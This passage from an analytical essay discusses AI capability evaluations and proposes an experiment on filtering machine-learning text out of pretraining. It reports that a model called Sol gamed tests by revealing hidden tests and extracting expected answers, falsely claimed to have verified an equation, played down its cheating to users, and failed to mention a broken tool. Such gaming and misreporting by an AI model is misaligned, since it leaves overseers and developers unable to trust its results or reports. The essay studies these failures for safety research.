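| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It based its judgement on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so the judgement is an informed opinion rather than an independent measurement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post, although METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result. The judgement is about Sol. The public assessment of Astra is OpenAI's own, which places the model below High in self-improvement.

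Cheating matters for learning by experiment, because an agent learns about training from a trial only if the result reflects the change it made. In METR's tests, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass, and on another task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. OpenAI describes a similar episode from its own research, in which Sol edited a draft to say it had computed and verified an equation, when the script had only assigned the known answer. A team that relied on such a result could waste a large training run.

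But this is poor evidence that models lack know-how. When the UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine-learning tasks with impossibly high targets, Sol often played down its cheating in messages to the user while calling it cheating in its reasoning, so it can recognise a bad experiment. A developer might be able to train the behaviour away without teaching the model anything new about machine learning, and OpenAI has apparently made progress. In one OpenAI test, the model has to answer questions that normally require a search, but the search tool is broken. Sol failed to mention the broken tool 77.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for Astra.

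OpenAI also warns that its capability tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. A longer time limit, more training or different software around the model could reveal abilities that the tests missed. With one GPU and five hours, an agent has little time or compute left to recover if its first idea is wrong, and human teams rarely work under such limits.

### The comparison that is missing

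These results don't show what restricting the corpus would do, because there is no sign that any of the models was trained on a restricted one. OpenAI mentions filtering personal information and certain harmful content out of its training data, but doesn't mention filtering out machine-learning research. When Astra fixes a bug, we can't tell from the score whether the skill came from papers and code it read in training, from the private files it had open, from practice during reinforcement learning, or from some mixture of these.

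Testing a model on material newer than its training data is a partial solution, and OpenAI already does this in cybersecurity. Astra scored 100% on a public set of known software flaws, but succeeded 31.5% of the time on flaws disclosed after its training data ended. The gap was wider for GPT-6 Sol, which fell from 81.7% to 5.5%.

Some of the drop comes from the scoring, since the public set gives credit for partial progress. The newer flaws may also be harder. But OpenAI suspects that familiarity with old flaws inflated the public scores. In one case Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different one from the following year and used that. If training skills depend on remembered text to a similar degree, restricting that text would have a large effect. Nobody has published an equivalent test for machine learning, which would need faults whose fixes appeared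 only after the model's training data ended.

Even in that test, the model would still have been trained on all the older background text. To measure the effect of restriction itself, researchers would need the pair of models described earlier, one trained with machine-learning text and one without. They could give both models the same training jobs and vary whether the models get papers, whether they get a laboratory's private records, and how many trial runs they are allowed. The natural measure is how many GPU-hours each model needs to reach a fixed target. These measurements would replace the invented numbers in the earlier search example.

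| Possible result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The restricted model does as well as the other from the start | General knowledge of code and mathematics is enough, and restriction achieves little |
| It starts behind but catches up after more trials | Restriction buys a delay, and the extra GPU-hours measure its length |
| It catches up once it has the papers | Restriction works only if the developer also controls what the model can look up |
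| It catches up only with private records | Access to the laboratory's files matters more than the public corpus |
| It doesn't improve even with papers and trials | A model needs background from training to make use of either, and restriction is powerful |

The restricted model would also need to match the other on ordinary programming. Otherwise, it might fail because the filter had removed too much code, and the researchers would mistake this for the effect of missing machine-learning research. If both models practised on training jobs during reinforcement learning, the restricted one could learn much of what the filter had kept from it. Researchers could measure this effect by running the experiment with and without that practice.

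The main practical obstacle is model size. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained have 6.9 billion parameters, which is probably too small to manage a training job. If both models in the experiment failed at everything, the results would not show what difference the text made. A model that could do the work would cost far more to pretrain, and the experiment needs two. A laboratory could halve that cost by training one model with its machine-learning knowledge in a separate module, then testing it with the module on and off. This would work only if the module held most of what the model had learned about the subject.
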